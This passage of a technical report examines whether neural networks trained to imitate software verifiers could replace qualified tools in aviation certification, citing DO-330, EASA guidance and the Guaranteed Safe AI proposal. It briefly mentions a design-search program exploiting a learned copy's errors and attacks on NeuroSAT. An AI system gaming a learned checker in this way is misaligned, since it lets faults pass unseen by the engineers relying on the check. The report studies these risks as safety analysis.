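- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate verification and could fail to detect an error, if developers also use the results to justify reducing *other* verification or development work.
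- Criterion 3 covers other tools that could fail to detect an error.

A learned copy that decides whether software is safe would come under criterion 2 or 3, depending on how developers use its verdicts. If they also skip some tests because the copy found no violation, criterion 2 applies.

Developers don't have to qualify a tool if they verify its output by other means. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools, which may not need qualification if their users fully and independently verify the output. If users rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

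Under this principle, a developer who relies on the copy alone has to qualify the copy. In the other two arrangements, the developer relies on the verifier for every accepted design and so has to qualify the verifier instead. The copy can wrongly reject a design, but that doesn't put a fault into an aircraft.

Requiring two learned copies to agree probably wouldn't avoid the problem. Pothon considers whether a pair of "dissimilar" tools could replace one qualified tool, and reports that specialists disagreed. In his view, the developer must first take measures to prevent both tools from making the same error, and even a shared software library could rule out the pair. Two networks trained on the same verifier's labels would share much more than a library.

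### Qualifying a network

Qualification is demanding even for a conventional verifier. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the software verifier of that name, calls qualification the most significant remaining obstacle to using ESBMC in certified projects. The developers would need a document that specifies what the tool does and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and a system that ensures engineers use only the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification.

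A learned copy would have trouble with several of these requirements. A network's errors can be scattered among ordinary inputs, which makes it hard to specify where its coverage ends. Resolving an anomaly usually means retraining the network, since there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining changes the tool. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that after such a change, DO-330 calls for requalification, with an impact analysis to identify which parts of the earlier qualification remain valid. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so its developers may be unable to show that any of the earlier evidence still applies. Having to requalify after each change also makes it difficult to keep retraining a copy on new results, as Reddy and Karmakar did to stop their program from exploiting the copy's errors.

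The formal methods supplement is stricter still. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the supplement emphasizes *sound* methods, and *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* adds that developers must provide evidence of soundness. A network trained on verdicts has no such evidence, however accurate it is. Its developers might argue that its results are equivalent to some amount of testing, but they couldn't present them as formal proof.

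If a network wrote proofs, developers could take the easier route of qualifying a small proof checker instead of the network, because they would rely only on the checker. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated this approach for model checkers that write proofs. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues) reported a case study with the model checker Kind 2, which showed that the approach is feasible.

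### European rules for machine learning

EASA is also writing rules specifically for AI, mostly for systems that assist pilots and air traffic controllers. It published a first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

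Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate line of work alongside the rulemaking for 2024–2027. Industry groups are also writing standards. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the aviation standard ED-324, and mentions that ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

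The most detailed guidance so far is EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which isn't binding but gives developers an early indication of what EASA may expect. Under this guidance, developers have to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions the network is meant to work in, and show that their test data covers all of it. They also have to test the network's stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions.

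One of the expected tests covers every pair of the parameters that define the domain. If developers divide each of ten parameters into ten ranges, the 45 pairs give 4,500 combinations of two ranges, which is a manageable number to test, but the ten parameters together have ten billion combinations. Pairwise testing could easily miss an error that occurs only when three conditions coincide, so it gives much weaker assurance than a sound verifier would.

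Developers often convert or compress a trained network before installing it on an aircraft, and they have to show that this hasn't damaged its required properties. EASA anticipates that they will need more than testing to do so, and will have to use specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Replacing a verifier with a network is a far bigger change than converting a network to another format, so it would be strange to accept weaker evidence for it.

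EASA (2026) released a new version of the concept paper for comment in June, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

### Probabilities in AI safety proposals

Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm is impossible.

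A proof about a probability can still be sound. If a vehicle has two brakes that fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, then both fail together with a probability of one in a million. The reasoning is certain even though the conclusion is a probability, so the result is as reliable as the assumptions about the brakes.

A statistical guarantee for a learned copy is different because the verdict itself may be wrong. If a copy confirms that a system meets the one-in-a-million limit, but 1% of its confirmations are wrong, the risk could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 times the limit. A proposal can therefore allow probabilistic guarantees without allowing a verifier that is only probably right.

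### Conditions for relying on a learned check

Phan et al. and EASA both allow a network that nobody rechecks, but only if its inputs come from a bounded space. For a monitor built for one machine, a simple program can reject any state outside the tested range. EASA's operational design domain also limits the inputs, and its concept paper warns that a network may perform poorly if developers reuse it in a different domain.

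The inputs also have to keep resembling the test data. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. An operator using a learned copy could run the verifier on a random sample of the designs the copy passes. In the example with 10,000 designs, a sample of 50 would contain about four faulty ones, and the chance of finding none is about 1%. This works only where the verifier can finish, so it can't reveal a problem confined to the hardest designs.

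A learned copy should replace a safety check only where inputs are not chosen for their effect on the copy. Statistical bounds assume this condition, and the attacks on NeuroSAT show how quickly accuracy can collapse when it doesn't hold. A monitor that reads a machine's own protected sensors may meet the condition, but a copy that screens designs from outside companies may not. A copy that guides a program searching for better designs does not meet it.

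Finally, the users must be able to tolerate missed faults. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. In the worked example, relying on the copy alone instead of using it as a filter saves 7,250 verifier runs but lets 600 faults through, or about 12 runs for each fault. If a run costs $10, this saves money only if a missed fault costs less than about $120. A missed fault may well cost less than that in an early draft that the verifier will examine before release, but not in the last check before an aircraft flies.
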